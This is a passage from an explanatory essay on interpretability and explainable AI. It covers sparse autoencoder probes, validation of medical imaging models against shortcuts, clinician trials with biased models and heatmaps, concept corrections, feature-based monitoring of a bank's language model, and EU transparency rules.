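*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained on the original activations across 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding SAE probes to a set of simpler methods gave no overall improvement when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, the conditions in which the researchers expected SAEs to help most. With ordinary data, SAE probes beat the simpler methods on only 2.2% of tasks.

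They also tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, which is closer to the problem of shortcuts. SAE probes often did worse than simple ones on this data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. "Mentions of living rooms" was a reasonable label for the examples people had seen, but it was too broad.

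Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped the team notice a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two kinds of text fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space. The researchers then found that a simple probe could have led them to the same conclusion, because it also responded most to punctuation when they ran it over ordinary text. Two of them had first published their results under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", but after improving the simpler methods they changed the title and reported substantially more negative results.

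The simple probe could replace the SAE in this case because labelled examples of human and AI-written text already existed. An auditor can likewise train a probe to predict a diagnostic model's answers. But a probe combines all its evidence into one direction, whereas an SAE may separate it into several features that a person can judge one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this as a possible advantage of SAEs. One SAE feature also did better than the simple probe on sentences that a dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

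*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in language models and for steering models towards them. Differences between average activations were best at detection, and prompting was best at steering. SAEs were not competitive at either. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) answers part of this criticism. It used labelled data to select and name SAE features, which brought SAE steering close to the level of LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute. Poor feature selection may therefore explain much of the earlier failure. But this method still needs examples of the concept in advance, so it doesn't help an auditor find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

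### Validation without explanation

If explanations are this unreliable, a hospital might do better to rely on tests alone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful evidence of a system's accuracy should matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has a long history of plausible theories that supported useless or harmful treatments.

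Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also argue, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient and may give doctors unjustified confidence. They recommend validating models thoroughly on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere. The results with planted shortcuts support their view, since people who saw explanations but had no warning didn't reject the faulty model. Testing the model with the tag removed would have exposed the fault.

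The usual reply is that tests cover only the conditions that somebody included. Suppose a new type of implant makes the X-ray model fail, and one patient in 5,000 has it. A test on 1,000 patients has an 82% chance of including nobody with the implant:

(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.82

No test, however many patients it includes, can show how the model will handle an implant that comes onto the market later. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because a tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's input depends on local scanners and routines. DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so validation there can miss them.

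The pneumonia model supports this reply. Past records from hospitals that treat asthmatic patients aggressively can't reveal its fault. A trial in which the model decided who got treatment could reveal it, but only by putting patients at risk. An explanation could alert a doctor before the trial began.

But the reply shows only that tests are incomplete, and explanations may not catch what they miss. An auditor studying the X-ray model before the implant existed would have had no reason to ask about it, and the maps would have had nothing to highlight. Explanations are most valuable when they suggest a shortcut that somebody can test, as the maps of the source tag did for Lapuschkin and colleagues. Validation may be enough on its own if outcomes are known quickly, mistakes do little harm and conditions rarely change, but a hospital can't count on any of these for triage.

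### Checks, repair and retesting

The developer can put the checks in an order that reflects the strength of the evidence:

1. Write down the intended regularity, its known rivals and the conditions in which the hospital will use the model. Do this before looking at any explanation, so that a plausible map can't influence what counts as success.
2. Run a decorrelated test for each known rival. If the model fails, repair it before paying for an audit.
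3. Have an auditor look for unnamed shortcuts by grouping attribution maps and studying the features whose ablation changes the output most. A radiologist should judge each feature without knowing what the developer suspects.
4. Turn each suspicion into a new behavioural test, for example by editing the suspected cue in or out of an X-ray. Drop it only if the test could have detected an effect and didn't.
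5. Validate the model at hospitals whose data played no part in the earlier steps.

She can also measure how good the auditor is by mixing in models with planted shortcuts and models that have passed every test, which Denain and Steinhardt call counterauditing. Ten planted shortcuts would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, since finding six of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. That is still better than assuming 60%, and the models that passed would give the rate of false alarms that *AuditBench* lacks.

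If a check shows that the model relies on a shortcut, such as a marker on X-rays, the best repair is usually to change the data, for example by collecting X-rays on which the marker is equally common among sick and healthy patients. If such data aren't available, the next options are to crop or cover the marker, or to remove the model's features that carry it, as in SHIFT. Removing features is riskier, because other features may carry the same information and later parts of the model may compensate for the loss. If none of this works, the remaining options are to restrict the model to hospitals where the marker isn't informative, or to abandon it.

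A repaired model has to go through the checks again, like any retrained copy, because it may rely on the next best shortcut once it can no longer use the marker.

But repeated testing makes a pass less convincing. Suppose the developer retrains the model ten times and every version still uses the marker. If the test misses 5% of such models, independently each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She should report how many versions she tried, and leave one hospital's data untouched until she has chosen a version to release.

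## Using explanations during operation

Once the X-ray model has passed its checks, a hospital can give it to a radiologist who didn't build it and has no time to test it. For each patient, she sees the model's diagnosis, perhaps with a coloured map or a few labelled features, and has a few minutes to decide what to do with it.

### Accept, reject, correct or hand on

The radiologist has four options:

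- Accept the diagnosis. An explanation supports this if she can check it against the X-ray, for example by finding an opacity where the map highlights one.
- Reject it and rely on her own judgement. She might do this because the explanation points to the scanner's marker, or because she knows about a recent operation and the model doesn't.
- Correct part of it. If the model computes its diagnosis from named concepts, she can lower the score for "opacity" and see whether the diagnosis changes.
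- Hand the case on to a colleague. This makes sense when she can't tell whether the model is right, but it takes up the colleague's time.

A bad explanation doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. If the model relied on the marker, she has a reason to disregard its answer, but the patient may still have pneumonia.

### Appropriate reliance

An operator relies appropriately on a model if she accepts its advice when it is right and doesn't when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and the model is right about 80 of them:

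| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Rejects right advice (of 80) | 20 | 4 |
| Accepts wrong advice (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Rejects wrong advice (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 82 |

With explanations, her accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but she accepts 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 8. The explanations have mostly made her more willing to agree. If she had accepted every diagnosis, she would have been right 80 times.

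Her improvement also depends on how good the model is. If it is right for a share *p* of patients, and she goes on accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates, the explanations change her accuracy by:

0.2 × *p* − 0.3 × (1 − *p*)

In this example, explanations lower the operator's accuracy when the model is right less than 60% of the time. At a new hospital where the model is right only half the time, they would lower her accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%. A trial should therefore include wrong advice and report separately how often people accept it.

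### DARPA's programme

DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and was due to last four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its target user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Explanations were meant to help these users understand when a system would succeed or fail. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

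The plan was to compare people given full, partial or no explanations, and to measure their performance, appropriate trust and satisfaction. Some early reports were positive. For example, the SRI International team said its explanations substantially improved people's performance in initial studies.

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Oregon State University, reports more mixed results. In the experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. At 14 points, they predicted its next move and then saw the move it made. With the move, one group saw attribution maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each option, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both was significantly better than the group without explanations at describing how the AI made decisions.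 Success at predicting its moves varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving.

The team then gave people a procedure to follow, based on the after-action reviews that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Users write down what they think should happen, watch what does happen, explain why, and suggest how the AI should have decided differently. In a later experiment with a different game, everyone saw the same explanations but only some people followed the procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the AI's ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. But the participants were experienced players studying a recorded game, so this is better evidence about what would help an auditor than about what would help a radiologist working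 through a queue of cases.

In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow recalls that the programme's aim in 2016 was appropriate trust among users who know little about AI. Later research has often used technical measures of explanations instead. There are now many of these, such as complexity and consistency, and researchers define and apply them differently.

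### Clinicians given biased advice

US regulators had hoped that clinicians could use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

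The first two cases had no AI advice, and accuracy on these averaged 73.0%. The next six had advice, from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. By random assignment, 231 clinicians saw only the models' predictions, while 226 also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced them. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first two cases, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

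| Advice | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased advice did much more harm than the standard advice helped, and the heatmaps reduced that harm by only 2.3 points. The confidence interval is −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have increased the harm slightly or reduced it moderately. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave a loss of about 4 points. With the standard model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Unlike the explanations in the invented table, these heatmaps didn't clearly increase reliance on wrong advice, but they didn't protect people from it either.

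One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice, because the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Most of the harm came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

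The study used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Clinicians with more experience reading heatmaps might have done better, but most hospitals would be using such a model with clinicians like the participants.

Other trials give little reason to expect more from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an attribution heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

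*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it could show whether explanations made people accept good advice, but not whether they also made people accept bad advice.

### Correcting a model's concepts

A concept bottleneck model lets an operator correct a mistake she sees in an explanation by changing a concept's score. In earlier tests, researchers automatically replaced wrong scores with the true values, and the models became more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people make the corrections.

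In the first study, 12 dermatology experts each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model that was right on 70% of these photographs gave a diagnosis for each, along with scores for 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The experts could change any score with a slider and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Seven of them made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the diagnosis.

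Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Half the experts also saw attribution maps. They were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others, but with so few people this difference could be chance. All the experts had concept explanations, so the study can't show whether the concepts improved their diagnoses.

On photographs where experts used the sliders to change a score, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on photographs where they changed nothing. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the experts may have used the sliders because they already disagreed. Matching the model's accuracy also doesn't help if experts accept the wrong diagnoses. An expert who accepted 70 of 100 diagnoses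 from this model at random would, on average, accept 49 correct ones and reject 9 incorrect ones. She would be right 58 times, compared with 70 if she accepted them all.

The second study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model that was either 98.9% or 81.3% accurate. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The table shows how often people made the best move, leaving out those who also had attribution maps:

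| Group | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could correct concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Corrected concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players did better when they could see the concepts (*p* = 0.042), but the test was one-tailed, meaning it counted only evidence of improvement. A two-tailed test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.08, so the result is suggestive at best. Correcting the concepts brought no significant gain overall. It may have helped with the less accurate model, but players chose whether to make corrections, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

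People used the corrections sensibly. They made fewer as they got to know the model, but kept making about two per move when it had misread a card. In the dermatology study and with the less accurate blackjack model, their changes mostly left the concept scores at least as accurate as before. But only the less accurate blackjack model tended to give better advice as a result.

One likely reason is that models weigh concepts differently from people. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia when

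4 × opacity + 1 × blurred border

is above 3. For one X-ray, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the total is 1.7. A radiologist who sees a clearly blurred border raises that score to 1. The total rises to 2.6, and the model still doesn't diagnose pneumonia. Her correction is right, but it changes nothing because the model gives the border little weight. To correct the model effectively, she would need to know the weights as well as the concepts.

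### Why explanations protect operators so little

People may accept an explanation because it is plausible. Older patients do get pneumonia more often, so a clinician who realises that a model is responding to age might think this reasonable. Jabbour also points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. For example, a clinician who doesn't connect a highlighted collarbone with age won't learn from it that the model is responding to age.

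An explanation also isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same model and the same X-ray as the diagnosis. Suppose explanations look convincing for 72 of a model's 80 right diagnoses and 16 of its 20 wrong ones. When the radiologist sees a convincing explanation:

chance that the diagnosis is right = 72/(72 + 16) = 82%

The chance was 80% without the explanation, so she has learned almost nothing from it. Now suppose she uses a blood test that agrees with 72 of the right diagnoses but only 4 of the wrong ones. When the test agrees with the model, the diagnosis has a 72/76, or about 95%, chance of being right.

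Explanations take time to read. If a radiologist has four hours for 60 X-rays and each explanation takes a minute, reading them all takes a quarter of her session. Suppose the model is wrong about six patients and the explanations expose half of these errors. She then spends 20 minutes for each error she catches. If the screen shows explanations only for the 15 diagnoses with the lowest confidence scores, and these include four of the errors, she catches two errors in 15 minutes, again assuming the explanations expose half. This takes less time per error, but it won't help when the model relies on a shortcut and gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

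### Designs that helped

The after-action review has some of the best results, and one step of it could work in a hospital. People had to commit to a prediction of what the AI would do before they saw what it did. Dodge and colleagues think this kept people from passively going along with the AI, though they didn't test that step on its own.

The radiologist could likewise record her own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and pass the case to a colleague if the two differ. Suppose she diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly, the model diagnoses 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right for 60 patients and both wrong for 5, so they will disagree on 35. If the colleague decides 80% of those cases correctly, the final diagnosis will be right for 60 + 28 = 88 patients.

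This does better than the 82 in the earlier table without explanations, although it requires a second reading of 35 X-rays. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an X-ray that is hard for a radiologist may also be hard for the model. Explanations could still be useful to the colleague, who has only 35 cases to consider and already knows that either the radiologist or the model is wrong.

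Counterfactual explanations, which show what would change the model's answer, may also be easier to understand than heatmaps. The review of medical imaging cites an experiment in which 118 people saw either images altered to get a different diagnosis or one of two kinds of attribution heatmap. The counterfactual group did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

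A specific warning may help operators more than a better visual explanation. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people rejected a faulty model only when they had both concept scores and a warning about possible shortcuts. If the developer knows that the X-ray model performs badly on patients with a certain implant, the screen can display a warning to ignore the model for those patients, which the radiologist can follow without understanding any of the model's features.

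### Signals for specialists

A feature can also help during operation even if the operator never sees it. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal features and computations. A monitor of this general kind could track a feature's activation and alert a specialist when it goes outside its usual range.

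Suppose a bank's language model summarises 10,000 loan applications a day and makes a serious error in 20 of them. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm for 1% of the sound summaries. It produces 16 correct alerts and about 100 false ones:

share of alerts that are correct = 16/(16 + 100) = 14%

A team of specialists can check 116 summaries, so the monitor is useful even though most of its alerts are false. It also works without a correct label for the feature, as long as the feature still predicts errors. A correct label would help the specialists work out why the errors happen and whether an update to the model has changed what the feature responds to.

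The loan officer needs to know that the summary may be unreliable and that she should read the original application or send it to the specialists. An alert that "feature 20,417 is unusually active" would mean nothing to her, and a label such as "uncertainty about income" might lead her to doubt an applicant who has done nothing wrong. A bank can therefore monitor a model well even if the model's features mean nothing to the people who use it.

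### What European rules require

European rules call for roughly this kind of practical understanding. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its relevant abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires anyone to understand individual learned features. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Aviation has its own safety rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency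 (EASA) develops. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for explanations that users can understand, with the right amount of detail at the right time. A pilot may have only a few seconds, which is long enough to read a warning but not to study a learned feature. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance for consultation.
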